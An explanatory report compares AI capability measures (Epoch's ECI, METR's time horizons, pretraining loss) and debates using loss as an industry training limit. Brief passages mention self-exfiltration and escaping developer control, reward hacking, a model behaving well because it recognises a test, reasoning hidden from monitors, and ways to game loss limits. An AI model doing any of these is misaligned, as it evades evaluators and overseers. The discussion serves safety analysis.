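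Critics' stronger objection to the 2024 break is that the tests changed at about the same time. Benchmark developers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning just as companies began to train models for these skills. If the later part of the scale consists mainly of such tests, models that improved mostly in these skills will seem to improve faster in general. This change in what the scale measures can produce a sudden break, which a smooth change of scale cannot. The best check would be to give old and new models one broad set of tests that covers the whole period, with the same mix of skills at every level of difficulty.

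Another response is to use several scales. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) scores models and groups of people separately on different kinds of ability. The best models reached the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks, which take many steps of independent action, around the summer of 2026. On fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, they had probably passed average people but not experts. The forecast dates for passing the top groups are unstable because four of the ten runs of the calculation settled on a different solution, which moves the dates by anywhere from a few months to several years.

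### The top of the index and real work

Even a perfect ranking would not show whether a model is good enough for a particular job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a staff member proposed that researchers pick tasks people regularly do at work, give them to AI agents and repeat the exercise as models improve. Epoch AI later ran a trial of this kind, in November 2026, and none of the six models met its standard for an employee. Kelly Hong, who reported the results, notes that the six included the two models with the highest ECI values, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

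The ECI's ranking could still be correct despite this result, because the index compares models with one another and no score on it marks the level of a competent employee. The trial also involved only one employer, Epoch AI, which judged its own kind of work by its own standard. Still, the trial is evidence against reading a record ECI as a sign that models can take over whole jobs.

Freelance work gives similar evidence on a larger range of tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI agents complete paid projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation, at least as well as a professional did. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent when the test came out succeeded on 2.5%. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5 was less than five ECI points ahead of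 Claude Opus 4.8, yet it completed almost twice as many projects. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on the index but completed fewer projects. A model that leads another by a few ECI points can therefore do much more useful work, or less.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. A model built only to find security flaws could therefore be dangerous and still rank low. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index uses many tests that the general index leaves out, and it can include models that have no general ECI.

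The ECI is more stable than any single benchmark because it has no ceiling and can include new tests. However, it needs a steady supply of new tests, and its past values change with new data and methods. It is easy to interpret as a ranking and, with the curves, as a set of expected test scores. A point has no meaning outside the scale, and claims about the size of a gain depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. The general index is moderately relevant to risk because more capable models can usually do more harm, but an index built from tests of one dangerous skill would be a better guide to the danger from that skill.

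## Time horizons: AI capability measured in hours of human work

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours of skilled human work instead of points on an arbitrary scale like the ECI's. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours. A thousand separate one-hour math problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up.

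### From success rates to hours

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. An AI agent with tools for writing and running code then attempts each task several times. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced this method and fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

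success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a human takes on the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of that time, whereas the ECI estimates it from AI scores.

Suppose a model has the following success rates.

| Human time | Success rate | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|
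| 15 minutes | 89% | 8 |
| 1 hour | 67% | 2 |
| 4 hours | 33% | 0.5 |
| 16 hours | 11% | 0.125 |

Each fourfold increase in task length divides the number of successes per failure by four, so β is 1. A 50% success rate means one success per failure, which the curve reaches at two hours, halfway between one and four hours on a logarithmic scale. An 80% success rate means four successes per failure, which puts the 80% horizon at 30 minutes.

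The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three sets.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
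|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps, such as picking out a certain type of file by its name |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks, such as writing a program to convert data to another format |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Machine-learning research engineering |

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days), which is 3.4-fold growth a year. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

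The pace has since roughly doubled. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace held, they would reach 167 hours around September 2027.

The 27-hour horizon is hard to compare with earlier values. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the older tasks. The doubling time between those two figures is almost eight months, but measured from the horizon of about an hour in March 2025, it is a little over four months. Neither is a proper estimate of the trend, because the tasks changed in between and the 12-hour figure was very uncertain.

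The same problem affects forecasts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered that much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure of 27 hours looks close to her original forecast, but nobody knows what the same models would have scored on a reliable extension of the old tasks.

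### The longest task in the set

Most people can picture 27 hours of work, a little over three working days, more easily than an ECI of 162. Hours also have no upper limit, since tasks can take weeks or years. But every set of tasks has a longest task, so a model that completes nearly all of them reaches a ceiling, as it would on any other benchmark.

In January 2026 METR (2026) had to extend its task set, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also removed or repaired some faulty tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger set, which had no task longer than 30 hours.

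Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 13 months of progress at the current pace.

Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but timing people on them is expensive. The original study used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours, and only about half of the attempts on the two sets of longer tasks succeeded. At that success rate, METR would need about 120 attempts to get three successful times for each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours. That is 4,800 hours if failures take as long as successes, or $480,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. By one estimate, from a reply in the forum thread *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench alone took several researcher-years. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months,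 the length of the tasks has to double every 3.6 months too.

When nobody has completed a task, METR relies on an expert's guess at how long it would take a person. Cotra notes that this is more common for long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models.

### A firmer trend than any single value

Some of the error affects all models alike. If the tasks are easier for AI than other tasks that take people as long, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon.

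*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) added the uncertainty in the human times to the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, because the times for those tasks, and therefore the newest models' horizons, would be too short.

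METR found that its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was sensitive to how it was calculated. METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made recent models' horizons up to 20% too long, then tried other reasonable methods.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other types of curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Only tasks that are not public | 12 hours falls to 7 hours 11 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 |
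| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% shorter for recent models |
| Correction for noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% shorter for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible |

The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from a few RE-Bench tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

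Because the 50% horizon is read from a fitted curve, it can fall when a model's results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When METR changed all those failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length than the results on long tasks alone would suggest.

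*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic objection that assuming a logistic curve almost guarantees steady exponential growth. This is partly right. In the example above, each task is four times as long as the one before, so a model that masters one more task each year has a horizon that grows fourfold a year. But if models had stopped mastering longer tasks, or had taken twice as long to master each one, the measured horizon would have flattened or grown more slowly.

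The same proportional increase in human time also does not always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth in horizons between about two and 30 minutes could reflect the tasks as much as any change in the pace of research.

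### Half the time or four times in five

Most jobs require workers to succeed at more than half of their assignments, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the simple explanation that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human task time. The success rate would then halve each time the task length increased by one 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For a 99% success rate the factor is only 0.0145, so a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is larger than a constant failure rate would produce, so the 99% horizon could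 be even shorter.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on the curve. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, but it almost doubled in METR's experiment with the easy tasks.

### Software, clean scoring and the choice of people

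Most of METR's tasks involve software, and METR agrees that horizons can be very different elsewhere. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. AI still fails at some spatial puzzles that take a person seconds, but it can quickly do other work that would take a person extremely long. The 27-hour figure therefore provides little information about AI's horizons in law or biology.

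The tasks are also cleaner than real work, since their instructions are complete and a computer can score them. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. This is good evidence against the claim that progress is confined to tidy problems, though even the messiest tasks were scored automatically. METR later found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

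The November 2026 update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

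Data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, extrapolated from METR's older results using the ECI. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

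Much of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's highest measured value is 27 hours at 50% success, so the 80% horizon is probably closer to five hours if the ratio found in 2025 still holds. That would still be about 27 times OpenAI's figure. Some real assignments may also be impossible for anyone to complete, which would lower the success rate. But Naam's comparison is strong evidence against treating METR's hours as hours of ordinary work at a company.

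Part of the remaining difference may depend on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues tested repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. In response, METR treats a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. This makes the number easier to interpret, but an employer who wants to replace an experienced employee needs a number based on experienced employees' times.

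The choice of people also affects the stability of the series. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to another benchmark, estimates how long a typical AI researcher would take without AI help, but METR let people use AI models on the RE-Bench tasks. As these models improve, people using them will finish sooner, and a task that counts as eight hours today might count as two in 2030. An equally capable AI agent would then have a shorter horizon. METR could prevent this by keeping the old times or banning AI help, but the unit would then be an hour of work as people used to do it.

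### What a long horizon adds to the danger

Many of the most harmful things an AI could do require a long series of steps. Kwa and colleagues give the examples of developing weapons and of a model copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running there without human control. A model that loses track of its task after ten minutes is unlikely to manage either, so a longer horizon removes one obstacle to both.

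In a June 2026 report on agents inside AI companies, METR (2026) found that the agents could finish projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in the search for security flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which an AI would probably need to escape its developers' control. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover, although people on several sides of the debate have used it as if it did.

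The most relevant success rate also depends on the danger. For an attacker who can keep retrying on a private copy of a web browser, a 50% success rate may be enough. However, GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If other models resemble it, unlimited retries would raise the share of such tasks they can complete only from half to about two-thirds. A 99% horizon would be a better guide to the danger from an agent that has to stay hidden, since it may be caught after one mistake.

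METR also does not test every important model, and in mid-2026 it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A dangerous model can therefore be missing from the series.

The trend in time horizons is fairly stable, but individual values depend on the tasks, the fitted curve and the people METR hires, and extending the series requires ever longer and more expensive tasks. The time horizon is easier to interpret than any other measure of general capability here, as long as readers remember that the hours refer to well-defined software work by someone new to the project. It is more relevant than a general index to dangers that require long, checkable technical work, such as hacking, but much less relevant to dangers that depend on deception or judgment.

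## Pretraining loss: how well a model predicts unseen text

To measure pretraining loss, researchers give a pretrained model a text it has not seen and record how well it predicts each token from the tokens before it. They can use the same text for years, and nobody has to write or grade questions. They also don't have to find ever longer tasks and pay people to do them, as METR does.

### Turning a sentence into a number

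Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The calculation uses only the probability of "chocolate", the token that follows in the sentence. Suppose each word is one token and a model gives the words after "I" these probabilities.

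| Next token | Probability p | Error, −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| really | 5% | 3.00 |
| like | 40% | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 2% | 3.91 |

The loss is the average error:

loss = (3.00 + 0.92 + 3.91) / 3 ≈ 2.61

Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of options:

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup> ≈ 13.6

On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 14 equally likely words. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 8%, the loss would fall to 2.15 and the perplexity to 8.5. Researchers also call loss "log-perplexity" because it is the logarithm of perplexity.

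A model that predicts text better also compresses it better. A compression program can use short codes for tokens the model rates as likely and long codes for unlikely ones, so the file is smaller when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually appear. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes language models as compressors and considers progress in compression key to understanding progress in AI.

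Loss is a result of training, while operations and dollars are inputs. A developer can reach the same loss with a large training run or with a smaller one and better algorithms. Loss also differs from a test score because the model has no task to complete. Every token counts equally, so a closing bracket in a line of code matters as much as a token in the key step of a proof.

Even a perfect model would have some loss, because people write things nobody could predict. If a file contains a random ten-digit number, the best possible prediction gives each digit a probability of 10%, which is an error of 2.30 per digit. The names programmers choose for their variables are also partly arbitrary. Every text therefore has a lowest possible loss, and nobody knows what it is for a real collection of text.

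### Thirteen OpenAI models on the same code

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, on text from OpenAI's own code. The code is not public, so the models should not have learned it from the web. Companies usually keep such figures secret, and Pachocki acknowledged that these would show competitors where OpenAI stands. OpenAI's researchers already relied on this text when they made GPT-4.5. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote them calling it their best held-out test (one kept out of training) and joking that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

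The German article KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with different values.

| Model | Loss | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
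| A newer model | About 0.76 | Major results on open mathematical problems |

The Chinese technology site 机器之心 (Synced) gives more exact losses for the newest models in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November has 0.732. If every model divides the code into the same number of tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra could compress it to a file about 23% smaller than GPT-3.5 could.

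Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks nobody may be testing for them yet. Pachocki bases this forecast on OpenAI's recent experience in mathematics. Soon after the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

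This is weak evidence for such a narrow range. A loss of 0.693 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, so a model in the range would be about as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. Nothing suggests that this level marks a threshold of ability. Pachocki also matched abilities to loss values after the models existed. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The newest models also had much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4, so their mathematical results cannot be credited to lower loss alone.

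Pachocki nevertheless wants AI companies to use loss, together with other measurements, to set "common limits". No company would go past a limit until researchers met an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Once researchers met the milestone, the companies would agree on the next limit.

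KIberblick also reports four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Companies measure loss on different data, so their figures are not comparable. A loss value does not show which tasks a model can do. It also does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. Finally, nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so it is unclear how much a given improvement is worth.

The unknown floor makes a large difference. In many experiments, the part of the loss above the floor has fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each tenfold increase in training compute. Suppose that percentage is 25% and the loss falls from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761.

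| Assumed floor | Loss above the floor, before and after | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.604 and 0.461 | About 9-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.304 and 0.161 | About 160-fold |

The same fall in loss could therefore be a modest step or an enormous one. If the floor is at 0.70, models will never reach Pachocki's range.

### The break in February 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the OpenAI data, fits two connected straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. For OpenAI's released models, going from 0.761 to 0.70 would take about five months at the newer pace and almost three years at the older one.

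The Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that METR now describes the fall as four to ten times as fast as before, depending on how one fits the trend. The newer pace is based on less than a year of data.

One possible explanation is that pretraining research has sped up, perhaps because AI does more of it. The LessWrong user gw offers a more ordinary one in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements and then used computing capacity it already had, the loss would drop sharply even if research had not sped up. gw doesn't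 claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

The early part of the record fits this account. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026. If the recent drop was mostly delayed progress, 0.04 is a better guide to the long-run pace than 0.022 or 0.156, and the curve should flatten again in 2027. If loss keeps falling at the newer rate, delayed progress will no longer be enough to explain it.

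Some of the break may come from how loss is measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart does not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divides the code into 3% fewer tokens, a model with GPT-4's total error would have a loss of 0.94 per token instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a clear improvement instead of almost none. Correcting for this would make the early decline steeper and the later acceleration smaller.

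The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. He is concerned partly that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a code test without making them better at everything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested 19 open-weight models on code, web pages and other text newer than their training data. Models that predicted one kind of text well usually predicted the others well too. This weakens Ord's objection, but the test did not include OpenAI's models. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test text is small, which makes every value less certain but matters less for comparisons between models tested on the same text.

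Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If GPT-6.2 Astra was trained with many times as much compute as GPT-5.2, larger training runs could explain most of the drop. If the two used about the same amount, better algorithms or data must have caused it. Losses for the same models on ordinary prose would show how much of the change is specific to code.

### Anthropic's curve and the missing break in the ECI

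Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own losses. 机器之心 lists these values from Kaplan's charts.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
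| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Claude Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Claude Mythos Preview to the November model. But the November model is unreleased. Companies release models some time after they train them, so a line from a released model to an unreleased one looks steeper than a line between two released ones. METR left OpenAI's unreleased model out of its trend. Anthropic's speed-up is smaller if the line ends at Claude Fable 5.2, which is on sale and has a loss of 0.237.

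According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's explanation, since a company that had not fallen behind on pretraining would have had less to catch up on.

METR found no acceleration in the ECI or in its own index at the time of the 2026 drop in loss, although general measures of capability should have sped up if the drop had made models better at everything. In a December 5 note, three METR researchers suggest that a model's results depend both on its loss and on how well it uses additional output tokens, for example to reason at length. OpenAI's models improved mainly at using output tokens in some periods and mainly at prediction in others, so their benchmark results could rise steadily while the loss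 changed in steps. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, and the research is unfinished.

The ECI's earlier history supports the idea. The ECI began rising roughly twice as fast around April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. A forecaster who watched only one of the two measures would have missed either that acceleration in the ECI or the 2026 drop in loss.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

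Some models have nearly the same loss but very different test results, which is the clearest evidence that loss is an incomplete measure. 机器之心 gives their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss on its own company's data | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
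| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, a larger gap than the 16 points between Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's strongest internal model. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not reflect. Kaplan lists this as the first drawback of a limit based on loss. If companies had agreed not to go below a pretraining loss of 0.89, they would have had to give up GPT-4.5 but could have built o3, which scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

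Ivanov estimated how much of models' progress does not show up in pretraining loss. For the 19 open-weight models, he predicted each ECI score from the loss of the pretrained model and the release date of the finished one. Together, loss and release date explain 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace would have continued without improvement in loss.

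On these figures, freezing loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over directly to the leading companies. If they could no longer improve pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which could speed up progress at a fixed loss. But reinforcement learning may bring smaller gains when the underlying model stops improving.

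### Why the two companies' numbers do not match

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean its models are three times as good at prediction. Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently, so two models that predict the same text equally well can have different losses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
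| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Loss per token | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Loss per byte | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Model B appears better only because its tokenizer splits the text into more, shorter tokens. If companies agreed not to go below a loss of 0.80 per token, only model A would comply. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes this problem, because the text has the same number of bytes for every model.

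Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that if Pachocki's proposal used a limit per token, Anthropic's models would appear closer to any fixed threshold, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Boaz Barak and others replied that OpenAI had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens would be easy.

Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 per token, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. Different tokenizers alone cannot explain this gap, because Anthropic's would have to split the same text into more than three times as many tokens as OpenAI's. The companies also use different test data, and some texts are much easier to predict than others.

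Comparing percentage declines in loss can also mislead, because the lowest achievable loss may differ between companies' texts. Loss fell by 28% from Claude 1 to Anthropic's best internal model and by 26% from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's. If the floor for Anthropic's text is higher relative to its loss, Anthropic has achieved a larger share of its possible improvement than OpenAI has, despite the similar percentages.

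A fair comparison would test every model on the same text, with the same amount of preceding text for each prediction. The last line of a detective story is easier to predict when a model is given the whole book than when it is given a single page. Testers would also have to keep the text out of every company's training data and present it in a format that suits all the models. Even then, some models, such as text-diffusion models, would be hard to include. They fill in many parts of a passage at once instead of predicting one token after another, so their training error is a different quantity.

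Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) wrote *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. They think an outside organization could fairly easily prepare a shared test text. Keeping the same text for decades is harder. Code written in 2022 may use a programming tool that was new then. If thousands of public projects have adopted that tool by 2030, the code will be easier to predict, even for a model that wasn't trained on that code. Fresh text avoids this problem, but then part of any change in loss comes from the change of text. Testing several old models on both texts would let researchers link the two series.

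### What a limit would do to the measure

Companies now have a strong incentive to make loss as low as they can. If they had to stop once loss fell below a certain value, they would have a reason to make it look higher. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z.

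A less extreme version of the trick would also work. If 1% of the tokens in the test text contain a Z and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a million, each has an error of 13.8, which adds about 0.14 to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then have a measured loss of about 0.84, which would hide most of a year's progress at OpenAI's recent pace.

Anyone who looked at the model's predictions would notice the missing letter. Larsen and colleagues worry more about subtler methods and about cases where it is unclear whether a company is cheating. For example, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once because this works better, and the usual loss might get worse as a side effect. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

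Kaplan's second drawback is that raising the loss costs a company almost nothing. As 机器之心 reports, a developer could change how quickly the model's parameters adjust near the end of training, add other training goals, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training data. After reinforcement learning, the finished model could be just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss, but to lower its ECI, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most other measures, though a company could easily manipulate it by sabotaging its results on a known text.

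The third drawback Kaplan gives is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing what people want. As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated test of misaligned behavior, on which lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent Claude models, scored 3.19, while Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

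The better-pretrained models behaved better, but the evidence comes from only four models from one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognize that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. Stronger pretraining also poses a danger by making models' reasoning harder for people to check. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing their reasoning down. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also improves the AI systems that monitor other models.

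A limit on loss would also let research on algorithms continue. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would accumulate better methods that they could not yet use. If someone stole these methods or the companies lifted the limit, loss could drop very quickly. They also think it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could already turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human, and that this researcher could then build more capable systems without breaking the limit.

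They still support the proposal as one part of a broader agreement. A delay is useful even if some of the lost progress comes back later, and companies could improve a flawed standard once it existed. They would prefer it to restrict the development of better pretraining algorithms as well.

Kaplan would instead keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures: the ECI or something like it for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up AI research and how often people remain involved. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would test models before release. Kaplan also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new model for its own AI research. The combination covers the gains that loss misses, but some of the added measures have the problems described in earlier sections, and the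 companies would have to agree on how much each one counts.

### The case for keeping the record

Most of these objections apply to using loss as a limit, and a company has less reason to distort a number that triggers no obligation. As a long-run record, loss has advantages that no other measure here combines. Loss on the same text can distinguish GPT-3.5 from a model released four years later, while MMLU and GPQA Diamond each stayed useful for only a few years. The test gives a result for every token, so it can detect small improvements without hundreds of hours of human work. Companies that keep their old models can also test them on a new text in 2030, whereas METR can't go back and time people working as they did in 2020.

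Loss also reflects algorithmic improvements, which total training compute does not measure. Kaplan therefore considers loss a much better guide to capability than compute, and expects that a company may be able to stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan also calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

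Developers can measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them time to prepare. When OpenAI's loss dropped in 2026, its developers could have inferred that the next round of reinforcement learning would start from a much stronger model, even before anyone knew what to test for. A benchmark can show this only if someone has already thought of the right questions.

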